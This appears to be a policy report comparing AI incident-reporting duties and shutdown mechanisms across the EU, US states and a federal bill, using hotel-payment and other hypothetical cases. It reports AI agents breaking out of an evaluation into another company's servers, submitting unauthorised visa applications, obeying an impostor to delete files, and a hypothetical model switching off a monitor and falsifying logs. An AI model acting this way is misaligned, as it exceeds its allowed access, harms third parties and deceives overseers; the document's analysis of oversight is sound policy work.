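# AI incident reporting, compliance hubs and automatic shutdown compared

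## Reporting an incident and stopping a system

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Governments deal with such events in two main ways. They can require companies to report them to an authority, as nuclear plants and drug makers already must for incidents in their own fields. They can also make sure that a dangerous system stops, either because an official orders it or because its builders designed it to shut down automatically under certain conditions.

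Laws on reporting AI incidents and on stopping AI systems are both new. As of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted a duty to report incidents specific to general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim (2026) in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. New York has since adopted one. Stopping has had less attention: Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reviewed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in seven. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues write in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks depend on context and may show up only once people use a system, so lawmakers may not be able to rely on testing before it goes on sale.

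### What there is to stop

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that its developer has fitted to data. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Running the model to get an output is called inference. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet can cut everybody off by stopping inference. Once a company has published the weights, it can no longer do this, because the copies run on other people's machines.

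An AI agent is a system that uses tools such as a browser, a file system or a bank account to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Perez explains that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, which a conventional program that holds the account then executes. Ordinary measures, such as revoking the program's password, closing its account or cutting its connection, therefore work on the program whatever the model produces. But several parties usually control an agent, and stopping it at one point may leave the activity running at another.

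### From event to response

In a hypothetical case, a group of thirty hotels uses an agent to order food and linen and pay the suppliers. The company that built the underlying model is the developer, the company that sells the ordering system is the provider, and the hotel group, which uses the system in its own work, is the deployer. At six o'clock on a Friday evening, a faulty update shifts the bank details in the supplier list down by one row. The agent then pays each invoice into another supplier's account, making four payments an hour of about €1,500 each.

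For an authority to respond to an event, someone must detect it, someone must decide that it is reportable, the company must send a report, the authority must assess the report, and someone must then act.

Nobody notices the error until nine on Monday morning, when a laundry calls to ask for its money. By then the agent has sent 252 payments, about €378,000, to the wrong places. Monitoring software might have caught this sooner, but it misses some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Providers probably find it even harder to notice harm to outsiders, such as the unpaid laundry. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents could collect information and file reports, though the recipients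 would need to filter out floods of spurious ones.

The company, in practice often its lawyers, then has to decide whether the law requires it to report the event. Misdirected payments would not count under California's SB 53, which covers events involving such things as death, bodily injury and a raised risk of catastrophe. A more serious event may be reportable under one law and not another. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the event did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research centre GovAI. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the same event was reportable in the EU.

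Suppose, though, that the hotels fall under a law that sets the reporting threshold at a loss of €100,000. The group sends its report, and an official assesses it. The report alone suggests a bookkeeping problem, but matching reports that weekend from four other customers of the same provider would suggest a faulty product. According to Wei and Heim, the receiver of a report can then share the information, publish it, audit the company or take regulatory action. Here the authority might warn the provider's other customers and press the provider to withdraw the update. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that existing regulators can sometimes act on what the reports reveal, so the authority may not need new powers.

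The hotel group's clerk did not wait for any of this and cut the agent's access to the bank within ten minutes of the laundry's call. The official route will often be too slow to limit the damage for the company that has the incident. It mostly helps other customers and whoever runs into the same fault later, and only if every step works. GovAI finds that present regimes do not reliably ensure that firms report such incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that other developers learn from them.

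A compliance hub is one office or portal that receives incident reports, often along with other filings that the law requires, such as safety plans and audits. It makes reports easier to send and assess, because a company files once and officials can look at the filings side by side, sometimes on a dashboard that sorts them by urgency. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub of this kind for AI in the United States. Cybersecurity already has a working hub. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products on the EU market have had to use a single platform to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. One national response team receives each filing and forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available (Help Net Security, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for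 actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency normally gets a copy at the same time. Even with a hub, a company still has to work out for itself whether it has anything to report.

Suppose the ordering system has a rule, written before the trouble began. If more than three payments in an hour go to accounts that the suppliers have never used, the system closes the agent's connection to the bank and calls the duty manager. The fourth wrong payment leaves at seven on Friday evening, the connection closes, and the loss is about €6,000. The system still detects the problem, by counting payments, and acts on it. But nobody has to decide whether the event is reportable, write a report or have an authority assess it before the connection closes, because the rule replaces those steps.

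The rule would not always work well. If the agent had ordered ten times too much linen from the right supplier and paid the right account, the rule would have let the order through, whereas a clerk would have questioned the size of the delivery. If four suppliers changed banks in the same week, the rule might halt a healthy system, which engineers call a false trip. The halt could also cause harm itself. If closing the bank connection also stops the food orders, guests get no breakfast on Sunday, and the system has not reached a safe state, one in which it does no further harm, even to those who depend on it.

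### Capability, authority and trigger

The phrase "kill switch" is used for three different things, which are separate in the hotel case. The password that the clerk could revoke was a stop capability, the technical means to halt a system. Her right to revoke it was authority, and an order from a court or a regulator to do so would have been a stop order. The rule about unfamiliar accounts was an automatic trigger, a measured condition that starts the halt without a human decision at that moment.

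Perez divides the matter a little differently, asking what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. The last two questions apply to every stop, whoever makes it. With an automatic trigger, somebody has decided beforehand what evidence is enough, usually by setting a numerical threshold.

Laws often cover only one of three things: the capability to stop an AI system, the authority to order a stop, or the trigger for one. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the human overseer of a high-risk system be able to halt it with a stop button or similar means. Perez points out that this obligation comes with no rule about who may order a halt or on what evidence. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an emergency shutdown only when an agency requests it, so it confers authority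 but contains no trigger. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July and which remains a proposal, covers capability and authority in separate clauses. Large AI companies would have to keep the means to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use those means after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. No clause in the bill makes a system halt automatically.

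Lawmakers have decent reasons for writing such partial laws. A shutdown capability is the easiest to require by statute, because the people who run the system still decide whether and when to use it. Authority lets officials respond to events that no one foresaw, but a company can carry out an order only as precisely as its systems allow. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A statutory trigger is the hardest to write, because lawmakers have to name a quantity that a machine can measure and that actually indicates danger.

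The case for a trigger is that people who are able and allowed to stop something may still not do it. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and was caught in its steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later. Agents can make the opposite mistake and obey too readily. Perez also cites an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files on the instructions of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent had no way of checking whether he had the authority to give those instructions.

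Perez also tried to measure which element is missing in practice. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded some 1,400 incidents from the public AI Incident Database, under a protocol fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, no stop occurred. Where a stop was possible but absent, the gap was mostly legal for deepfakes, fraud and other informational or economic harms, because someone could have intervened but no one had clear authority to. For vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means were mostly missing. The 80% may well be too high, because a public database would seldom include a halt that a company made quietly. The split between legal and technical gaps is more useful for drafting a law, since it suggests that requiring stop buttons would do little about deepfakes.

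### A duty to tell and a rule that halts

A duty to report requires a company to disclose incidents and penalises it afterwards if it doesn't, but it does not forbid anything that the AI system does. Fines under the EU AI Act, for example, can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The drafters need to know fairly little in advance, which suits a technology whose failures keep surprising the people who build it. They have to describe a kind of harm, and the wording can be somewhat loose because people will apply it with the facts in front of them.

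The weak point is that the company applies the wording first and has every reason to read it narrowly, while the authority can judge only what reaches it. Heavier penalties are not a simple fix. Wei and Heim note that a voluntary system meant for learning would fail if fear of fines deterred reporters, and that systems with both learning and accountability as goals are rare in practice because the two tend to call for opposite designs.

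Automatic enforcement acts on the conduct itself by blocking the payment or ending the run, and the argument about whether it should have done so comes later. The drafters must know in advance which quantity to measure, at what value danger begins, what a safe state looks like, and what the operator must show before the system may run again (the restart condition). They must also judge when to intervene before there are any facts, possibly for thousands of deployments at once, and when they get it wrong, a false trip harms users who did nothing wrong. When a reporting duty fails, by contrast, the harm usually just goes on for longer.

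A rule requiring automatic shutdown is demanding, and it makes most sense where harm spreads faster than officials can act. Perez judges that courts and agencies are weak at handling catastrophic harms that unfold too quickly for anyone to build a record. He argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself before summoning a person. Certified flight-control systems already go further and can override the pilots.

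With a stop order, an official examines the facts of the case, as with an incident report, but the system is halted before the order is reviewed. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime, and could later challenge it in a federal appeals court. The bill would also give the company fifteen days to report the incident, so an order issued in the first hours would have to rest on whatever the Secretary had learned some other way.

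## Which events must be reported, by whom and how fast

None of the reporting duties in the EU and the United States would clearly have caught the hotel group's misdirected payments. The EU requires reports about AI in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and border control, and about the most capable general-purpose models. The American state laws apply only to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A program that orders linen fits none of these categories, and the fault was in a supplier file.

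Illinois has joined California and New York in requiring reports from AI developers, and the White House has begun to make its own demands. EU and American duties compare as follows.

| Rule | Who reports | Which events | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies since 2 August 2026, but the rules on which systems are high-risk start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
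| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Applies since 2 August 2025; models already on the market by then have until August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Three kinds of event that caused harm, and deception of the developer that shows a raised catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
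| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Adopted; signed December 2025 |
| *AI Kill Switch Act* | Companies earning $500 million a year or more from very large AI systems | Resisting shutdown, concealment, loss of control, or at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | 15 days | Bill |
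| White House demand | AI companies | Security incidents involving their models | None published | No known means of enforcement |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act places the reporting duty on the provider of a high-risk system. A system counts as high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). It also counts if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one.

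The provider has to report any serious incident, which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), which quotes the definition, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined and that companies have complained of the confusion.

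The European Commission's draft guidance treats ordinary faults such as misclassifications, drops in accuracy and downtime as malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* (2025). Whether a fault must be reported therefore depends on the harm that follows. For fundamental rights, only large-scale infringements count, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). If a hiring tool wrongly rejected one applicant, its provider would not have to report it, but it probably would if the same fault affected ten thousand applicants.

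The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets an outer limit of fifteen days from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to ten days when someone has died, and to two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. Oddly, a provider may therefore get two days to report a discriminatory hiring tool and ten to report a fatal malfunction. Perhaps the drafters thought that it takes some inquiry to link a death to a system, while a failing power grid needs help at once.

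The Act allows an incomplete first report, which makes the short limits easier to meet. But the time limit can also run, "where applicable", from when the deployer learns of the incident, so a provider may lose days if a customer is slow to report it. Under Article 73, makers of medical devices, and providers in Annex III areas who are already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules, need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. They report other incidents through their own sector's channels.

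The reporting duty in Article 73 is most likely in force but will have little practical effect until December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with the requirements for those systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so the reporting duty kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to until the classification rules take effect. A cautious company might still choose to report, because a firm that sells recruitment software, for example, can already see that recruitment is in the annex.

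Even after those dates, many systems may not be covered. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt unless the design changes significantly. Under that wording, a provider that launches a private-sector product in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might never have to report an incident. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Union also took machinery out of the main regime. The Commission must add equivalent duties, including a version of Article 73, to the separate machinery regulation, and they should apply by August 2028.

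The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025, and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). In July 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the final version had still not been published. Companies therefore lack a finished explanation of the definition's vague terms, though the explanation won't matter much for at least another year.

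### General-purpose models in the EU

A separate article, Article 55, covers the models themselves. It requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's name for the most capable ones, to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but a company whose model was already on sale by then has until August 2027 to comply.

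The Commission published a Code of Practice to accompany these rules on 10 July 2025, and a reporting template for these models followed on 4 November. According to the European Union, such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law, though providers may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

Companies and officials argue mainly about the threshold for reporting. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had notified the EU's AI Office, which enforces the Act for these models, of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not formally reported an episode in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, or another in which its AIs used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be reading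 "serious incident" rather narrowly. That reading is arguable, because the Act's definition requires harm and stray messages on a website may not count as harm.

People disagree about whether the Act covers a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. According to Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed information about security incidents in cybersecurity tests. Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

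### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws, by contrast, were drafted out of concern about catastrophes caused by a handful of models, and they don't cover hiring tools or exam software. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, both laws apply to anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and they place extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities doing academic research. In California, small frontier developers must also report, but the Attorney General can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, only from large ones. New York can seek $3 million for a repeat violation.

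The event that sets off the duty is a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois, whose law is called SB 315, define the term identically. It has four categories, and three of them need actual harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury;
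- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, where "catastrophic" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.

The categories on weights and loss of control both require "death or bodily injury". They therefore don't cover the theft of the most capable model's weights if nobody has yet been hurt, or a model that escapes its operator's control for a week without injuring anybody.

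Only the deception category can apply before harm occurs, and it has two conditions. The deception must happen "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which protects researchers testing whether a model will lie. It must also occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The testing exclusion probably did not rule out the Hugging Face case. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI designed its evaluation to draw out hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke deception. They find the catastrophic-risk condition hardest to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the monetary damage was limited. It is also unclear whether the agents deceived anyone or merely used every means they had to finish the task.

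California requires a report within fifteen days of discovering the incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Suppose an engineer sees strange log entries on 1 March, the security team has good reason to suspect deception by 5 March, and the lawyers confirm it on 12 March. New York's report is due on 8 March, four days before the lawyers finish. California's is due on 16 March if "discovery" means seeing the first strange log entry, and on 27 March if it means the lawyers' conclusion. A company can therefore gain some time in California by taking longer to reach a conclusion, but much less in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

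### The federal government

No US federal statute imposes a comparable general duty on AI developers. In October 2026 the White House Super Intelligence Force, a working group named for the administration's term for AI, declared that reporting and fixing security incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying Axios, adds that the announcement specified no way of checking compliance and no penalty.

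The demand came after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August, and another in May. The department processed none of them. It is unclear what rule a company would break by not reporting the next such case, since a lawyer would have no text to consult. Such a demand can still work through pressure, because the large developers deal with Washington constantly.

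The *AI Kill Switch Act* would supply a text. Its fifteen-day deadline for reports would run from the moment a company becomes aware of a "covered incident". The bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives counts four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
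- concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by rewriting its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

Three of the four events on the bill's list require neither injury nor catastrophic risk, so the bill covers much more of what a model does than the state laws do. But it also has a wider exclusion for testing. It leaves out anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. California excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception in question. The Hugging Face break-in began inside an evaluation and ended on another company's servers, and the bill does not make clear whether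 the exclusion would cover such an event. Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so a prosecutor could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion still applied. Developers learn a lot about dangerous behaviour from tests, so this exclusion could matter more than anything on the list.

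### Harm that happened and harm that might have

The regimes differ mainly in whether harm must have occurred. The EU's definition requires actual harm to people, rights, property, infrastructure or the environment, though the harm need not be dramatic. The laws in California and the states that followed it have four categories. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which covers models that deceive their developers, requires no harm, so it is the only one that catches trouble early.

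So neither side requires reports of near misses in general. Arnold and Llerena argue that they should, because a law that covers only incidents with mass casualties or enormous damage gives the government information it would have read in the newspaper. Companies know things that officials don't about what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. An escape that hurt nobody reveals as much about a faulty safeguard as one that hurt somebody, and sometimes the difference was luck. Arnold and Llerena also object that the laws require a report of a deception only if it shows increased catastrophic risk, when judging that usually takes the details a report would supply. They would have companies report anything likely to change the understanding of a risk, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Model theft and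 loss of control would count even if nobody was injured.

One argument against requiring near-miss reports is their volume. Suppose a developer runs 200,000 agent tasks a day, and its monitors flag one in a thousand as an attempt to get round a restriction. That makes 200 possible near misses a day and about 73,000 a year from one company, most of them trivial. A state office that received them all would learn less than it would from ten good reports. Near misses are also hard to define, because the limits of "could have caused harm" are much less clear than those of "caused a death". For example, when a model tries to get out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment built to contain such attempts, it is unclear whether each attempt is a near miss or a sign that the sandbox is working.

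I worry more about how incentives affect testing than how they affect reporting, because a company that must report whatever it finds can protect itself by testing less thoroughly.

Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this danger, but answer that the law should set minimum testing requirements, so that companies gain no advantage by skipping tests, and that companies could report near misses anonymously or in aggregate. Reporting at fixed intervals would also spare engineers from writing to officials while they are still containing a problem. The evaluation organisation METR has argued for periodic reports because they remove the pressure to rush assessments just before a launch.

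California already has a channel that would suit near-miss reports. According to Gluck, large developers there must send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Adding totals of near misses and a description of the worst few would take little extra work. Immediate reports would then make sense for a short list of events that are serious even when nobody gets hurt, such as stolen weights or an agent that has gained access to a third party's computers. This split would mostly resolve the objection about volume and limit the objection about definitions to the short list.

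### One system, one cause

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) raise another objection in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. The EU's draft guidelines for Article 73, they argue, assume that a single system directly causes a single occurrence. They point to Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose although nobody had agreed to raise them. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems triggered one another and the market lost nearly a trillion dollars of value within minutes. An investigator could not have traced either event to one broken program. They want the guidelines to recognise explicitly that interactions between several systems can produce unexpected behaviour.

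The objection is sound, but two of its examples don't suit it well. Fuel pricing and share trading are not among the Annex III areas, so providers of AI systems for those uses would probably not have to report under Article 73, however the Commission words its guidelines. The other example, false data spreading through networked AI that controls a power grid, fits better because Annex III covers critical infrastructure.

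The Act itself is also broader than the draft. Its definition includes harm to which a system leads "indirectly", and a provider must report when there is a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, as described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), treat several AI systems as one when their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. They extend the idea to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. This helps when one company splits a product into parts, but does little when harm comes from uncoordinated interactions between rival companies' systems.

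### Three events

Three hypothetical cases show how much the definitions differ. In each, the EU's postponed rules already apply and the *AI Kill Switch Act* has passed in its present form.

A company in Lyon sells a program that screens job applications to 400 employers in six EU countries. After an update, the program marks down anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history, and it rejects mothers far more often than fathers. A journalist discovers this four months later. Employment is an Annex III area, discrimination breaches fundamental-rights law, and the scale is large, so the provider must report within fifteen days, or within two if the case amounts to a widespread infringement. If the program went on sale before December 2027, the company may first argue that the update was too small to be a significant change of design. In the United States nobody has to report this,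 even if the program runs on a frontier model, because no one has died or been injured and the model has deceived no one.

In a hypothetical case, a developer in California uses an unreleased frontier model to speed up its own software. The model finds that a monitoring program is slowing the work down, switches it off, and writes false log entries to hide this. An engineer notices two days later, before any harm has occurred. In the EU this is most likely not a serious incident, because no harm followed. In California it may be a critical safety incident, since the model deceived its developer to defeat monitoring during ordinary work, but the company's lawyers will argue that a faster build does not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". If they lose that argument, the company has fifteen days to report in California and, if it also operates the model in New York, 72 hours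 there. Under the federal bill, the only question would be whether the system concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism, which it did. The company could still object that the bill covers businesses that offer such technology to others, and that it has not offered this model to anyone. If the same thing had happened in a test of whether the model would falsify its logs, neither California nor the bill would require a report.

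In the last case, three grid operators in an EU country run balancing software from three providers. A faulty sensor leads one program to sell power, another responds by drawing down its batteries, and the third disconnects a substation. A town loses electricity for five hours, and a man who depends on a ventilator at home dies. Each program worked as designed. The power came back, so the disruption was probably not "irreversible" and the two-day limit does not apply. The death must be reported within ten days, but the Act does not settle which provider has to report it. If "indirectly" is read broadly, all three do. The draft guidelines assume one system and one cause, and on that reading each provider can check its own logs, find no malfunction, and conclude that another provider should send the report. The American rules would not apply even if the blackout had happened in Sacramento,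 because none of the three programs is a frontier model and the bill's threshold is ten deaths.

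## What a report should contain

What a company should write in an incident report depends on how the authority plans to use it. Wei and Heim list the policy goal first among the seven dimensions of their framework for designing reporting systems.

An official who uses reports as an alarm needs to know within hours which product has failed, whether it is still running and who else uses it. An investigator looking for the cause needs logs, version numbers and design documents, but can wait weeks for them. A statistician needs very little about any single incident, provided that every company uses the same categories. For the hotel group's misdirected payments, the official might need only two sentences naming the ordering system and Friday's update. The investigator would want the supplier file from before and after the update. The statistician would need only "Financial loss, about €378,000,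 faulty data".

Authorities tend to want incident reports to serve several purposes at once. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), Article 73 serves to detect risks early, ensure accountability, allow quick action and build public trust. A form long enough to ensure accountability will delay action unless the company can fill it in in stages.

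### Four templates

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for reports under Article 73. The Commission's form for general-purpose models, which accompanies Article 55, follows a list of contents in the Code of Practice.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a framework that any country may adopt. The OECD says its staff drew 88 possible criteria from existing databases and classifications and cut them to 29, seven of them mandatory. The fourth template is a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) sets out components for a mandatory reporting regime and counts near misses as incidents.

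| | Commission: high-risk systems | Commission: general-purpose models | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft, September 2025 | Published November 2025 | Voluntary framework | Proposal |
| Timeline | Start, end and detection; the day the provider knew it had to report; the day of the next report | Start and end, approximate if necessary | Dates of the incident | Dates of the incident |
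| Identity of the system | EU database number, name, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions | The model involved | How people use the system, how autonomous it is, which other systems it interacts with | Technical documents, such as the developer's published description of the model |
| Cause | Likely cause at first, root cause at the end | Chain of events at first, root cause at the end | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | Detailed causal information from the outset |
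| People harmed | Estimated number of users | "Victim or affected group" | Kinds of people and bodies, such as children, trade unions or businesses | People and entities affected; also how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can repair it |

Even the dates can be hard to supply, because the Commission never defines the end of an incident, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. For the hotel group, it could be ten past nine on Monday, when the clerk cut off the agent, or the day weeks later when the last supplier got its money. Sidhu and colleagues' template defines the end as the moment the system works normally again, and reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The Commission's high-risk form does have a useful field for the date on which the provider became aware that the event was reportable. An authority can subtract the date of detection from it to see how long the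 company took to decide that the event was reportable.

The same form is weaker at identifying the system. It has boxes for a lot number and a firmware version and once refers to the "manufacturer", which suggests that the drafters started from a form for physical products. The "Model" box, next to the catalogue number, evidently means the product's model, and nothing on the form identifies the underlying AI model. If the provider of the hotels' ordering system builds on another company's model, and that company replaces the model overnight, the product's version number may stay the same, in which case the report will not show the change.

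Sidhu and colleagues also criticise the Commission for its narrow focus on users. The criticism is fair for the high-risk form, where the only people counted are affected users. That count would include the hotel group but leave out the unpaid laundry, which isn't a user. The form for general-purpose models avoids the problem by referring to victims.

The OECD and CSET templates require far more information about causes at the start than the Commission does. Fixed categories make reports easy to compare, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers. But a company that must choose a category before it has investigated will often choose wrongly, and the error then goes into the statistics. It is better to let the company choose after it has investigated.

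### What a company can know, and when

Both EU regimes use staged reporting. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers the most capable models, requires a first report within days, updates at least every four weeks until the company has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The company may leave gaps in the first report if it records what it does not yet know. On the form for high-risk systems, the provider marks each report as initial, follow-up or final. The form for general-purpose models has no such field, according to act legal, so an official may have to work out from the contents whether a report is final.

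The high-risk form also allows a final report concluding that the event was not reportable after all. A company in doubt can therefore report on the second day and withdraw the report on the twentieth by giving a paragraph of reasons. Neither regime treats a report as an admission of fault, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

On the first day, a company usually knows what people saw the system do, when somebody noticed, roughly who was hurt, and what it has done about it. The compulsory fields should match:

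- a person whom officials can telephone
- the product and its version
- the behaviour that people observed
- the kind of harm, and to whom
- the time of detection
- whether the system is still running
- whether other customers use the same version

Neither of the Commission's forms has a field for whether the system is still running, which an official would probably want to know first. The company should also have to fill in the fields for the number of people affected and the suspected cause, but it should be allowed to answer "unknown". If it does, it should have to say when it expects to know more, so that the answer doesn't stay "unknown" for months. The high-risk form has a similar field, for the date of the next report.

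In Sidhu and colleagues' template, the reporter first describes what the system did, without explaining why, and then lists suspected factors. This small change is worth copying because a first guess at the cause can easily influence the description of events.

Engineers can usually reconstruct the order of events within a week or two, so the follow-up report should have to include it. That report should also have to give the exact version of the underlying model, every recent change to the system, the number of people affected and how the company counted them, and a list of the evidence the company has secured. The Code of Practice puts the chain of events and a description of the evidence in the first report, which is probably too early when the deadline is two days.

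The final report should contain the cause, the safeguards that failed, the total harm, the repair and the test that showed the repair worked. It should also correct any errors in earlier reports. In this report, the Commission requires providers of high-risk systems to state whether they have reviewed their risk assessment, and providers of general-purpose models to describe related patterns from their monitoring, including data on near misses. Some near misses therefore do reach the EU authorities.

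### What agents add

A company can often describe an ordinary misclassification with one input and one output. But an incident involving an agent may stretch over hundreds of steps in which the agent reads documents, uses tools, stores notes and exchanges messages with other agents, and the mistake may lie in any of those steps.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, started from the methods that aviation investigators use for human error, which trace an accident back from the crew's mistake to the way the airline is run. They sorted the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

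- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data and its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model.
- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information that the agent works with.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term implies nothing about whether the agent has a mind.

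For each group, they then asked what an investigator would need to confirm or rule out a cause. The answer was activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools.

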